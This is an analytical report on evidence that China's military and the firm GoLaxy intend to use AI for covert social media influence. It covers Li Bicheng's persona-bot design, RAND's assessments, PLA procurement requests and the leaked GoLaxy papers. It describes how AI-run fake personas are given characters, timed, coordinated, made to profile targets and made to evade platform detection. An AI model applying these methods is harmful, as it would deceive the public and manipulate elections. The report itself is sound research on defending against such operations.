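# Evidence that China's military and technology companies intend to use AI for social media manipulation

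## What the evidence is about and what it could show

China's government, like those of Russia and Iran, runs covert campaigns on foreign social media. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the ruling Chinese Communist Party rather than of the state, have written about using artificial intelligence to do much of this work. Two sets of documents describe how this would work. One is the published research of Li Bicheng, an information-warfare specialist from the PLA's institutes. RAND, an American policy research organisation, analysed his research in 2023 and 2024. The other is a set of leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, which researchers at Vanderbilt University disclosed in 2025.

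People disagree about how much these plans matter. The plans describe in detail how software would write the posts, give each fake account a character, choose when to publish and coordinate the accounts, but the campaigns that platforms and researchers have caught so far have mostly had small audiences. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) treats Li's articles as an early sign of a flood of AI-assisted disinformation. A few months later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave a reason for doubt in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), which acknowledged that Chinese officials may be wasting money on ineffective campaigns because they think the Party leader, Xi Jinping, wants them.

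### Terms

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in a target population, often while hiding who is behind it. Poynter (2023) reported the FBI's finding that the most common kind uses fake identities and fabricated stories to discredit people and institutions. Astroturfing means using fake accounts to make a view look widely supported. A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, trace malicious social bots to at least 2010. A persona is a fake account's invented identity, including its history, habits and opinions.

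A hypothetical example shows how these terms fit together. "Uncle Chen", a retired bus driver from Kaohsiung, joins a Taiwanese baseball group on Facebook. For eight months he complains about relief pitchers and posts pictures of his lunch. Three weeks before an election, he writes that the government is spending pension money on American missiles, and a few dozen other regulars agree. Chen is a persona, or made-up person, and his account is a social bot because software writes his posts and replies. If the office that runs his account also runs the accounts that agree with him, the agreement is astroturfing. The influence operation is the whole effort, including the officials who ordered it.

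Uncle Chen's eight months of baseball talk resemble a tactic that researchers from Base 311, the only PLA unit publicly known to specialise in influence operations, recommended for Facebook in 2018. They suggested joining existing communities, chatting about harmless things, and introducing the political message when the time is right. A person can run an account like Uncle Chen's, but AI makes it cheap to run ten thousand, all with different personas. This is why Marcellino and colleagues see a big advance in the plausibility of the messenger and only an incremental one in the message.

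### Five things evidence can establish

Arguments about Chinese manipulation often fail to distinguish between intent (someone wants to do it), capability (they have the means), use (they have done it), reach (real people saw or engaged with the content) and effect (the content changed what those people believe or do). Proving any one of these does not prove the next.

Li's own work shows that intent can precede capability by years. In June 2019 he and two co-authors, one of them from Base 311, published a design for a network of software-run personas. The design depended on a component that could write posts to suit a persona's age, job and temperament, but Marcellino and colleagues point out that the large language models that can do this well were not available to him. Even with a good model, an army still has to fit it into its own systems and habits. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026),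 in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decisionmakers are starting to recognise major challenges in doing so.

In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that the PLA could adopt generative AI for influence operations if it chose, but he had no direct evidence that it had done so. The PLA could download an open model, and even the original ChatGPT would have been more than good enough. It may have been using the technology without this being visible in public sources, or it may have been slow to adopt it or decided against it. It had at least one reason to hold back, because a language model can produce statements that the Party forbids. For example, ChatGPT answered "China" when Chinese experts asked it where COVID-19 originated.

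Before Taiwan's election of January 2024, Taiwanese officials said that China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, was producing videos about President Tsai Ing-wen with AI-generated voices and fake presenters. If they were right, this is evidence of actual use and not only of intent. The videos reportedly had little reach online.

A campaign can have a large measured reach and still change little. In 2023 Meta reported that more than half a million Facebook users had followed at least one fake account in a Chinese network, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino judged the network's real-world results marginal. The half million may also overstate how many people read the posts, because the network relied on click farms in Vietnam and Brazil, businesses that sell artificial engagement. To show an effect, an investigator would also have to estimate what people would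 have thought without the campaign, which follower counts don't measure.

It is safer to reason backwards from a campaign that reached a real audience, because such a campaign was evidently possible and somebody evidently ran it. Identifying who ran it is harder. According to Marcellino and colleagues, nobody had definitively proved a connection between pro-China content and the Chinese government as of 2023, although independent researchers, platforms and several governments agreed that Beijing was manipulating social media.

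### Inputs and outputs

Output evidence consists of accounts and posts observed on a platform and attributed to an actor, such as the network Meta reported. Input evidence consists of plans, research, funding and tools, such as Li's design. Most public work has relied on output evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun argued in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021) that this was a mistake.

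Their case was Taiwan's local elections of November 2018. Officials from Taiwan's National Security Bureau blamed the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for cyber and information warfare, and suggested it had about 300,000 personnel. But Taiwan published nothing comparable to the American intelligence assessment of Russian interference in 2016. Outside researchers tracked suspicious posts and debated their impact, but few read what the PLA had written. Some Taiwanese scholars even used the wrong Chinese term for the PLA's concept, which suggests they had not started from its texts.

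RAND's later studies of Li make the same argument. An investigator who works from a campaign's posts sees it only after it has run, and only if somebody catches it. Attributing it to a particular Chinese body is very difficult. The investigator must then infer the intentions and abilities behind the posts, a method that Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls inherently "incomplete and retrospective". This method cannot reveal a tool still under development, and it probably over-represents clumsy operations, because good ones are harder to catch.

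A journal article shows that its author held a view and an editor accepted it, but not that a commander read it. PLA authors also recycle their work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found two articles on ChatGPT whose authors had published the same material again within a few months, so a simple count of articles overstates the PLA's interest. Analysts can also read too much into a text. In 2017 a graduate student at a PLA political academy wrote a guide to sounding Taiwanese online. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun took it to suggest that the goal of manipulating Taiwanese social media had become pervasive across the PLA, but one student's guide is weak evidence for that.

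In his testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treated the scarcity of articles on generative AI from the Strategic Support Force as one indication that the PLA was not yet developing the technology for influence work, but secrecy would produce the same scarcity. He also wrote or co-wrote the 2021 article and both of RAND's studies of Li, so the agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

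### The Party's turn to foreign social media

The Party feared social media before trying to use it abroad. During the Arab Spring of 2011, protesters in the Middle East organised on Facebook and Twitter, and several authoritarian governments fell. That February, anonymous internet users called for a "Jasmine" movement in China. The China Story's *Discontent in Digital China* describes the first rally, on 20 February, as a handful of curious onlookers and a few people who seemed ready to protest, outnumbered by foreign journalists and hundreds of police. The authorities still deployed security forces nationwide and made at least thirty-five arrests. Fair Observer reported that, at about this time, the Ministry of Public Security urged police to use microblogs to "guide public opinion". Public opinion guidance is the Party's term for steering what people say and think, at home or abroad.

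China then turned to foreign platforms. Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues divide this turn into three phases in *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love*, a RAND study from October 2024. From 2013 to 2016, the Party put new energy into propaganda, especially online, and some of this spread to foreign social media. China began experimenting with manipulation in 2017 and 2018, and fully embraced it from 2019.

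Writings from Base 311 show the change in more detail. Many came from the Huayi Broadcasting Company, which the analyst Mark Stokes has described as probably a unit of the base using a commercial name. In 2011 an editor there recommended reaching Taiwan through Chinese platforms such as Sina Weibo and through "opinion leaders". Three years later Base 311's broadcasters accepted that Facebook and Twitter had transformed propaganda, but still discussed them mainly as an aid to radio. Events in Taiwan then led them to take social media more seriously. In 2014 the Sunflower Movement mobilised online against a trade agreement with the mainland, and Ko Wen-je won the Taipei mayoralty with a skilful social media campaign. By 2015 Base 311's writers worried that social media was turning Taiwanese opinion against China in general. After Tsai's party won the January 2016 election, they called for more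 "online public opinion intervention".

In October 2018, a month before the disputed local elections, researchers from Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology listed the equipment they lacked. They named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service LINE as platforms that needed more study, and asked for faster work on synthetic voices and on automated analysis of users' moods. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun conclude that the PLA prepared a campaign against those elections and "may have executed" it. They are right to hedge, because the articles are evidence of preparation, and it would take other evidence to show that the PLA carried out the campaign.

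### From the Three Warfares to cognitive domain operations

Since the mid-2000s, the PLA had placed influence operations under the "Three Warfares". Psychological warfare targets an enemy's morale and judgement, public opinion warfare uses the media, and legal warfare uses legal argument to justify China's actions and constrain its opponents. The PLA treated social media as part of public opinion warfare.

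In the late 2010s the PLA increasingly adopted another concept for this work, cognitive domain operations, which shape how an adversary thinks and makes decisions. Its advocates divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga summarises their reasoning, an adversary that is not totally destroyed loses only when it decides to surrender, so the best campaign brings about that decision with as little physical destruction as possible. The concept covers far more than fake accounts. PLA authors speak of "reading the brain" (understanding how others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing them), "resembling the brain" (building better computers modelled on it) and "strengthening the brain" (improving their own side's performance). According to The Washington Times (2024), Pentagon analysts think the aims are to sway American commanders' decisions, demoralise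 troops and divide American society.

It is less clear how official these ideas are. Beauchamp-Mustafaga has no doubt that cognitive domain operations are the leading concept for the PLA's current online influence work. But the broader claim that the mind is now the main field of war comes from a group of researchers and is not the PLA's settled view. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, gives a different list of new domains, including space, the deep sea and biology. The PLA's standard dictionary of military terms, published in 2011, defines none of the new vocabulary. An enthusiast's article in the army newspaper is therefore weaker evidence of policy than its tone suggests.

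### Base 311 and the other bodies

Base 311, or Unit 61716, has a narrow mission, which Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* describes as psychological operations against Taiwan, using propaganda to sway opinion there in support of PLA objectives. The base answered to the PLA's General Political Department until the reorganisation that began in 2015 moved it to the new Strategic Support Force, alongside the army's hackers. The PLA abolished that force on 19 April 2024 and split it into three arms. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, places psychological warfare in a new Cyberspace Operations Base under one of these arms. Base 311 may have moved there too, but its current position is unconfirmed.

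It has plenty of company. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists six other Party and state bodies that are probably involved in online influence operations:

- the Party's Propaganda Department
- its United Front Work Department, which cultivates allies outside the Party
- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of State Security
- the Ministry of Public Security
- the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator

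The PLA is one of at least seven suspects for any given fake account. He assumes that it is among the better performers, partly because investigators so seldom trace an operation to it. But that could also be because it runs few operations.

### Defence against the United States

Chinese writers tend to present these efforts as a response to American ones. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) calls the Party "highly sensitive" to any perceived threat to its rule, and the 2023 edition said that Beijing regards operations against such threats as defensive. Chinese intelligence analysts have even used this argument to justify interfering in foreign elections through social media. In 2022 two PLA authors wrote that China "must have the courage to use social bots" in the face of Western smears. A July 2023 article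 accused Washington of building an "influence machine" out of generated content and personalised targeting. The suspicion has some basis, since the American press reported in 2022 that the Pentagon was reviewing its own clandestine psychological operations. PLA authors often recount such reports.

This habit makes intent harder to judge, because much of what PLA authors write about generative AI concerns what the United States might do with it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns against concluding from this that the PLA has no such intent itself, and the 2022 article supports him, because it moves directly from describing the threat to proposing the use of the same weapon. But describing an American bot network does not amount to proposing a Chinese one, and the case for intent is much stronger where a researcher sets out what China should build and how.

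## Military writings: Li Bicheng and the RAND studies

Li Bicheng wrote about using AI for social media manipulation in a series of papers between 2016 and 2023. Most of what English-language readers know about him comes from three studies by an overlapping group of RAND researchers. The studies draw on different amounts of his writing, and their conclusions differ in strength.

### The three RAND works

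Marcellino and colleagues published the first of the RAND studies in September 2023. Their paper is mainly about generative AI and uses China as its example. They drafted it in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and updated it lightly in May. For the material on China, they used four of Li's papers, other PLA journal articles and *PLA Daily*, the army newspaper. The Washington Times (2023) reported that RAND's research contracts with the US Defense Department funded the paper.

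In his February 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga addressed the narrower questions of how PLA authors viewed ChatGPT during 2023 and whether the PLA was adopting such tools. He used publicly available Chinese-language sources and spoke for himself, not for RAND.

The book by Smith and colleagues followed in October 2024. Its 183 pages cover Li's career, his funding, his designs and whether the designs would work. The researchers used a much wider range of sources, drawing on more than 220 Chinese journal articles and more than 20 English conference papers by Li, according to *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (Yang, 2024). Not all of these papers are about manipulating people. Li's publication list from his employer, Huaqiao University, includes a method for retrieving images and another for telling apart people who share a name.

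### Social Media Manipulation 3.0

Marcellino and colleagues divide fake accounts into three generations. In generation 1.0, simple programs posted text that people had written. The programs posted around the clock and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot. In 2.0, early machine learning gave accounts plausible waking hours, profiles filled with material from the web, and some ability to reply to real users. This generation also includes deepfakes, which are synthetic videos or recordings of real people. One from 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. In 3.0, generative AI writes the posts, makes the pictures and may also run the accounts.

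Before social media manipulation 3.0, anyone running a network of fake accounts had to choose between paying people to write convincing posts and using cheaper posts whose repetition often led platforms to the whole network. A language model largely removes this trade-off because it can write ten thousand different posts on the same subject almost as easily as one.

This is why the RAND researchers expect AI to improve the fake accounts more than the messages they post. A competent propagandist could always write a good lie about pension money, but nobody could produce eight months of baseball talk, like Uncle Chen's, for every account in a large network.

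The generations overlap. The authors concede in a note that the software behind deepfakes was already generative AI in the technical sense. They also say that convincing content is necessary for a successful campaign but not sufficient. Somebody still has to find a message that people care about, and a human may still have to make good memes. A language model also doesn't help anyone acquire accounts, although the authors think acquiring them was never much of an obstacle.

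### Li's career and papers

Li spent his career at PLA research institutions until he moved to Huaqiao University in 2016, and he no longer claims a PLA affiliation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga infers that Li's ties to the PLA continue, because Li still writes with PLA researchers and still receives PLA funding. However, Beauchamp-Mustafaga does not name a PLA grant in his testimony. The two grants that Marcellino and colleagues list came from the National Social Science Fund, a government fund outside the PLA.

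In October 2016 Li published a model of a system for "online public opinion struggle" (his university's list dates the paper to 2015). He wanted China to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance". Guidance can be domestic, but other passages show that he had foreigners in mind. The Washington Times (2024), in its account of the RAND book, lists Facebook and X among the channels in his design and quotes him on bots that would destroy "the enemy's opinion leaders", bury useful information and sharpen the enemy's internal conflicts. Like other PLA authors, he justified this as a response to a Western "online ideological offensive".

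Li published the design for software-run personas in June 2019 with Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao. He complained that existing automated posts were so impersonal that they were easy to identify and delete. In October 2020 he and three colleagues published a way of simulating the system. In January 2023 he and a co-author named Gong published a paper on putting emotion into machine-written text. They used a version of BERT, an older Google language model, that they had trained further for the task. Marcellino and colleagues therefore class the work as 2.0, although ChatGPT was already out.

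According to Yang, Li also wrote in 2023 that automated posting was still inefficient and that China still depended on human labour. If the PLA had a working version of his system by then, he either did not know about it or chose not to say so.

### The 2019 model

RAND's summary of the model gives it five functions, which run in this order:

1. The system receives orders from a command centre, along with a picture of the current state of opinion.
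2. It picks a writing model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and generates posts that fit a persona's character.
3. It adjusts the timing and method of the intervention as opinion changes.
4. It publishes the posts in keeping with each persona's habits.
5. It coordinates many personas so that they work together.

In Uncle Chen's case, the second function writes the complaint about pensions in a retired bus driver's voice. The third holds it until three weeks before the election, the fourth posts it at an hour when Chen is usually online, and the fifth brings in the few dozen regulars who agree with him.

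Li made this system part of a six-step process, which Yang describes. Operators gather information, choose their channels, produce content for each platform and decide when to release it. They then spread the material from several sources until it becomes a "hot spot", and build on the attention. According to The Washington Times, people would supervise but do little of the work.

Marcellino and colleagues compared the five functions with what language models could do in 2023. They found a clear match for writing the posts, and thought models might also help with timing, publishing and coordination because a model can plan a task, attempt it and revise. They did not list the first function, which depends on officials deciding what they want.

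A year later RAND was more confident. The book has a chapter of technical evaluation, and Yang quotes the book as arguing that existing language models were sufficient for Li's system and that China "likely has the capacity to operationalize the system". The judgement about the models is safe, since they have improved a great deal since 2024, but China's capacity is harder to check from outside because it depends on an organisation as well as a technology. Someone in the PLA would have to connect the model to thousands of working accounts, keep them active, and notice when their posts fail to engage readers.

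Li proposed to address that last problem by rehearsing campaigns. Yang describes a "supernetwork", a simulated environment that researchers are building from real-world data, cognitive science and network models, where they would test whether generated posts move opinion in the intended direction. This looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because simulated people change their minds according to rules the designers wrote. A campaign could succeed in the supernetwork and still fail with real people in Taiwan.

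### Other PLA authors

PLA researchers have written about "synthetic information", fake material made partly from genuine material, since at least 2005, before Li's papers. Marcellino and colleagues found proposals for videos of enemy leaders giving false orders to their troops, and for "explosive political news" about those leaders. The two 2018 articles from Base 311, one on missing equipment and one on blending into Facebook groups, are closer to what Li had in mind. They are also stronger evidence than most, because their authors belonged to a unit that would do such work.

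Not all PLA authors who favour social bots want Li's system. The 2022 article that urged China to "have the courage" to use bots proposed a cruder tactic, "information bombing", in which bots drown out an enemy's social network. Flooding a comment section does not require believable personas like Uncle Chen.

In 2021 a team from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force trained several models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians. The team used the models to predict the views of 20 senators and governors, sorted them into four political factions, and had intelligence analysts check the results. A version of BERT did best. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the purpose was to find politicians whom China could support or oppose in elections. He may be right, but the team said it wanted to help analysts judge American political leanings and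 the future of relations with China, which would also be useful to diplomats with no plans to interfere.

PLA authors paid little attention to ChatGPT until March 2023, then published articles about it in quick succession. That April, researchers including one from an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA wrote that bots could now have personalities and political positions, answer other users and keep up long conversations. They thought such bots would be more influential and harder to detect than human-run astroturfing. In June, four authors in *Military Digest* proposed "precision cognitive attacks", in which a model tailors messages to one person's preferences. They also thought a model could divide a society by steering people into small, closed groups.

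Much of this writing shows anxiety as well as ambition. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative AI* translates a commentary from the same April by Wang Wenbo, a columnist for the PLA's social media brand. The commentary expresses both resentment of American technology controls and fear of "color revolutions". The April researchers also reported an estimate that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, a gap that has since narrowed a great deal.

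### Language, culture and doubts

PLA researchers, most often Liang Xiaobo, regularly complain that the army has too few people who know foreign languages and societies well. Marcellino and colleagues point out that free translation software can already handle the words, but not the jokes, grievances and local habits that make an account believable. They partly blame the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, because it keeps propagandists from learning about the societies they are supposed to influence. Some posts aimed at Taiwan used the mainland's simplified characters instead of Taiwan's traditional ones.

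A model trained on Taiwanese social media would not make that mistake. This is probably the largest gain that generative AI offers the PLA, since the model supplies knowledge that the army would otherwise take years to teach. But the model needs data, and PLA researchers have complained that their own organisations don't share it.

Some PLA authors had doubts about the technology. In March 2023 Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned against both underestimating and overestimating it. The next month two authors in *PLA Daily* called its full military use "relatively far away", citing scarce training data, ethical problems and the difficulty of trusting a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Another article expressed doubt that models could handle puns and historical allusions, which they now handle much better.

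*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar misgivings among many Chinese defence experts, including worries about accidental escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on China's own forces. Such fears should slow influence work less than they slow targeting, because the PLA loses only one account if a fake persona posts something foolish.

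Political fear is a more serious obstacle. China's covert campaigns have mostly repeated the themes of its domestic propaganda, even where other themes would probably work better abroad. Marcellino and colleagues leave open whether the Party would let a model write anything unorthodox for foreigners. If it would not, the PLA could have thousands of realistic personas posting unpersuasive messages.

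### What the PLA has tried to buy

Tenders are better evidence of intent than articles, because a unit that issues a tender expects to spend money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Several cover parts of what Li described.

One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable "fake sample library", swap the faces in videos and generate whole scenes with voices. Another was for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse potential targets. A third was for a platform to simulate how information spreads and influence campaigns unfold on online social networks, which sounds much like Li's supernetwork. The paper describes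 no network of personas like his, although it also reports more general requests for automated content and for disinformation tailored to particular audiences.

Some of this equipment was for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems that one request sought for Tibet. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The requests are no longer online, and the authors do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations. The requests also do not show whether companies delivered the equipment or whether it worked.

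More recent studies say little about influence operations. The security company Recorded Future (2025) studied PLA articles, patents and procurement records on generative AI for intelligence work. It warned that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy and that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. Their summary stresses logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and does not mention influence operations. Persuasion may therefore be a small part of the PLA's plans for AI, though a broad review could miss a specialised field.

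### From articles to policy

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino draw the boldest inference from Li's papers, forecasting a flood of AI-assisted operations. In their October 2023 commentary, they call him "no outlier" and "the ultimate insider". They base both this description and the forecast on his long career at the PLA's top institute for information warfare, his publication in a leading military journal and his connection to Base 311.

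The facts are right, but two of them support less than has been claimed. Li had left the PLA institutes about three years before he published the persona design. His papers of 2016, 2019 and 2020 all appeared in one journal, *National Defense Technology*, which also published Base 311's equipment list in 2018, so the apparent repeated military endorsement may partly reflect the preferences of one group of editors.

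Academic incentives offer another innocent explanation. In January 2019 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should study how AI could help it guide public opinion. Li's design appeared that June, and the number of one of his two known government grants suggests that it also dates from 2019. A professor who works on text generation has good reason to describe his research in words the leader has just used. But a leader who asks for such research may also want to use it, so the timing supports either explanation.

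The co-author's affiliation with Base 311 is stronger evidence. A researcher at an operational unit co-wrote a design for the kind of work that unit does, not long after Taiwan had accused the PLA of interfering in its elections. The tenders add further support because they come from PLA buyers rather than professors, and a separate group of American researchers collected them. Together, the affiliation and the tenders make it likely that some people in the PLA wanted a system of this kind and that others were trying to buy parts of one. This evidence does not show that senior commanders adopted Li's plan.

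RAND's wording on this is not quite consistent. Marcellino and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Li "has likely helped the PLA operationalize AI" for information warfare. Five months later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified that there was no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers AI of any kind. But the earlier statement rests largely on Li's papers and connections, which show what he proposed and whom he knew but don't establish what the PLA put into service.

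Newspaper accounts of the 2024 book went further, with Yang writing that Li is "believed to be at least partly responsible for managing these campaigns", which would make him an operator as well as a designer. Nothing in the 2023 paper or the testimony supports that. The most direct claim that the PLA has put such technology into service comes from GoLaxy, a company that sells it. GoLaxy claimed in leaked papers that front-line units of the Strategic Support Force were using parts of its system.

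## Company documents: GoLaxy and its industry

The GoLaxy papers run to 399 pages, nearly all in Mandarin. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist who advises Vanderbilt University on national security, received them in April 2025. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that a trusted colleague sent him a link to the files, which included technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. Goldstein first took the files for spam, but that night he pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was sceptical and asked for more time with the files.

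The leaker was apparently an employee angry about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Such an employee might choose the most embarrassing files, so the 399 pages may not be a fair sample of the company's work. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

Goldstein and Benson revealed the papers in August 2025 in a guest essay for The New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. Times reporters reviewed the papers and published their own account. On 22 August, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted that the papers were still not public and that Axios reporters could not verify them. Three days later, Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts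 call for action* (2025) described a release in stages. Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

GoLaxy told The Times that it was not creating a bot network or psychological profiles, that it had done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections, and that it had no affiliation with any government agency. It also said that its products mainly use open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That last denial does not rule out building files on American politicians from their public posts, which a company could still call open-source data.

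After The Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website, and Goldstein saw a whole section on government relationships disappear. One deleted blog post described GoLaxy pitching its AI tools to senior police and security officials, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The deleted material makes the company's denial of government ties hard to believe, because GoLaxy had been advertising those ties. The deletions are weaker evidence of a bot network, because a Chinese technology company that fears American sanctions has reason to hide its government customers whether or not it runs fake accounts.

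### The Smart Propaganda System

In public, GoLaxy sells data collection and analysis of public sentiment. In the documents, it also offers to change that sentiment with a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro (unrelated to the camera maker).

GoLaxy starts by collecting social media data. The Times reports that it takes in tens of millions of posts and pieces of user data from Weibo, 1.8 million articles a day from the messaging service WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The Facebook figure is surprisingly low, given that Base 311's researchers had singled out Facebook as a place to reach Taiwanese people.

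GoPro is then supposed to look for political comments that Beijing would like to amplify or rebut, and build files on the people who make them, covering their values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. Li's similar model also gave the fake account a character, but RAND's summary of it mentions no files on individual readers.

GoLaxy then creates personas to suit the audience. The Taipei Times, citing Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reports that the company identifies influential people, analyses their psychology and speech, including dialect expressions, and invents a character with similar traits. An Uncle Chen created this way would resemble someone the baseball group already listens to.

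AI writes posts in the persona's voice, and the persona likes other people's posts, comments on them and argues with their authors. The system is supposed to detect shifts in opinion and adjust the messages. GoLaxy also wants the accounts to look human enough that platforms don't act against them. But Ohlberg (2026) points out in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, that the more carefully each account imitates a person, the more work it takes to run many of them.

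Most of this is a seller's description of a product, and some of the 399 pages read like marketing. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the papers contain no specific examples of a persona's conversations. GoLaxy says that GoPro "has already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", but those departments are presumably Chinese, so the sentence may mean little more than that some officials were pleased. Elsewhere it promises that GoPro will help the "easterly wind" overpower the "westerly wind", a phrase of Mao's. In *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, Schneier (2025) quotes a line from a press report on GoLaxy and another company whose documents leaked, that propaganda "must be marketed, financed, and maintained".

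### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the American profiles

The papers also cover work on real events, and the Hong Kong material comes closest to describing a completed operation. When Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, GoLaxy set out to counter opposition to it. According to Goldstein and Benson, the company examined 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts, picked out thousands of participants and opinion leaders, and used fake profiles to "correct" what they were saying. Nobody has reported how many people saw the replies. GoLaxy's own papers are the only published evidence that the campaign took place, and the company now denies it.

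Axios reported that GoLaxy had created personas with tools including a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and had allegedly used them in Hong Kong and before Taiwan's 2024 election. But DeepSeek didn't release that model, R1, until January 2025, so GoLaxy must have done any work in Hong Kong or before the election without it. The references to DeepSeek must describe a later stage of the company's work. The sources also differ on where those references appeared. The Times found them on GoLaxy's website, while Goldstein told Thomson, a reporter for The Register, that some of the papers contain them too.

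In a second campaign, during China's COVID lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policies, hoping to counter Western criticism and raise support for "Zero Covid". The Times compares the accounts to those of a Russian troll farm, an office where people write fake posts by hand. The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy.

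The papers show that, for Taiwan's January 2024 election, GoLaxy mapped Taiwan's government institutions, recording each one's political leaning, attitude to China and GPS coordinates, and profiled more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. In December 2023 it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion and proposed using bot networks to spread them. The Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy used GoPro to write or distribute anything for this election. Goldstein and Benson write that the company "struck again", but the details they give do not support a claim that strong. They describe it gathering data and making suggestions, and say only that it "most likely" supplied that data to somebody.

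Taiwanese officials have gone further than the papers. In September 2025 a national security official told the Taipei Times (2025) that disinformation and deepfakes in the 2024 campaign had put GoLaxy's work into practice. The official, who spoke anonymously, cited the Vanderbilt research and gave no example. In a January 2026 report, Taiwan's National Security Bureau accused Chinese state bodies of directing technology companies to collect personal data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders, including their personal connections and views on China. The Taipei Times (2026) does not name the companies, but California Insider's *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* names GoLaxy and Meiya Pico. The accusation supports the view that GoLaxy profiles people in Taiwan for the Chinese state, although the bureau may have relied partly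 on the same leak. It does not show that GoLaxy ever used its personas to communicate with them.

The material on the United States consists only of a dataset. GoLaxy claims to hold profiles of 117 members of Congress, more than 2,000 other political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump, along with journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs. Defense One describes the 117 as sitting members, but The Times, whose reporters saw the papers, says "current and former". All those listed were Republicans, though The Times thinks GoLaxy probably collected information on Democrats too.

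Goldstein and Benson take the profiles as a sign that GoLaxy may be preparing to expand into the United States. That is possible, but the documents don't show how detailed the profiles are or what the company does with them. Any foreign government with an embassy in Washington also tracks how members of Congress vote. Former American officials told The Times that spy agencies had watched GoLaxy for signs of interference and seen no evidence that it ran operations in the United States.

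### Owners and clients

In its denial, GoLaxy called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise," which is false. The Wire China, a business magazine, found in corporate records that government entities own almost a third of the company. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker on the American export blacklist. The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds another 20 percent through an asset management company.

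The institute also founded GoLaxy and supplies its leaders. Ohlberg describes the company as the commercial arm of the "Tianji Team", a group of Party members at the institute whose official materials praise their "high political awareness, indifference to fame and fortune". She names the chairman as Cheng Xueqi, a deputy director of the institute. The Wire China instead names Yu Zhihua, a longtime Academy researcher. The post may have changed hands, but both are Academy scientists.

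Sources also disagree about the company's age. Goldstein and Benson date its founding to 2010, but Ohlberg found an archived 2009 web page on which GoLaxy was already selling a Public Opinion Monitoring System. She traces its origins to a software laboratory that the institute set up in 1998. The most likely explanation is that the researchers were selling under the name before they registered the company.

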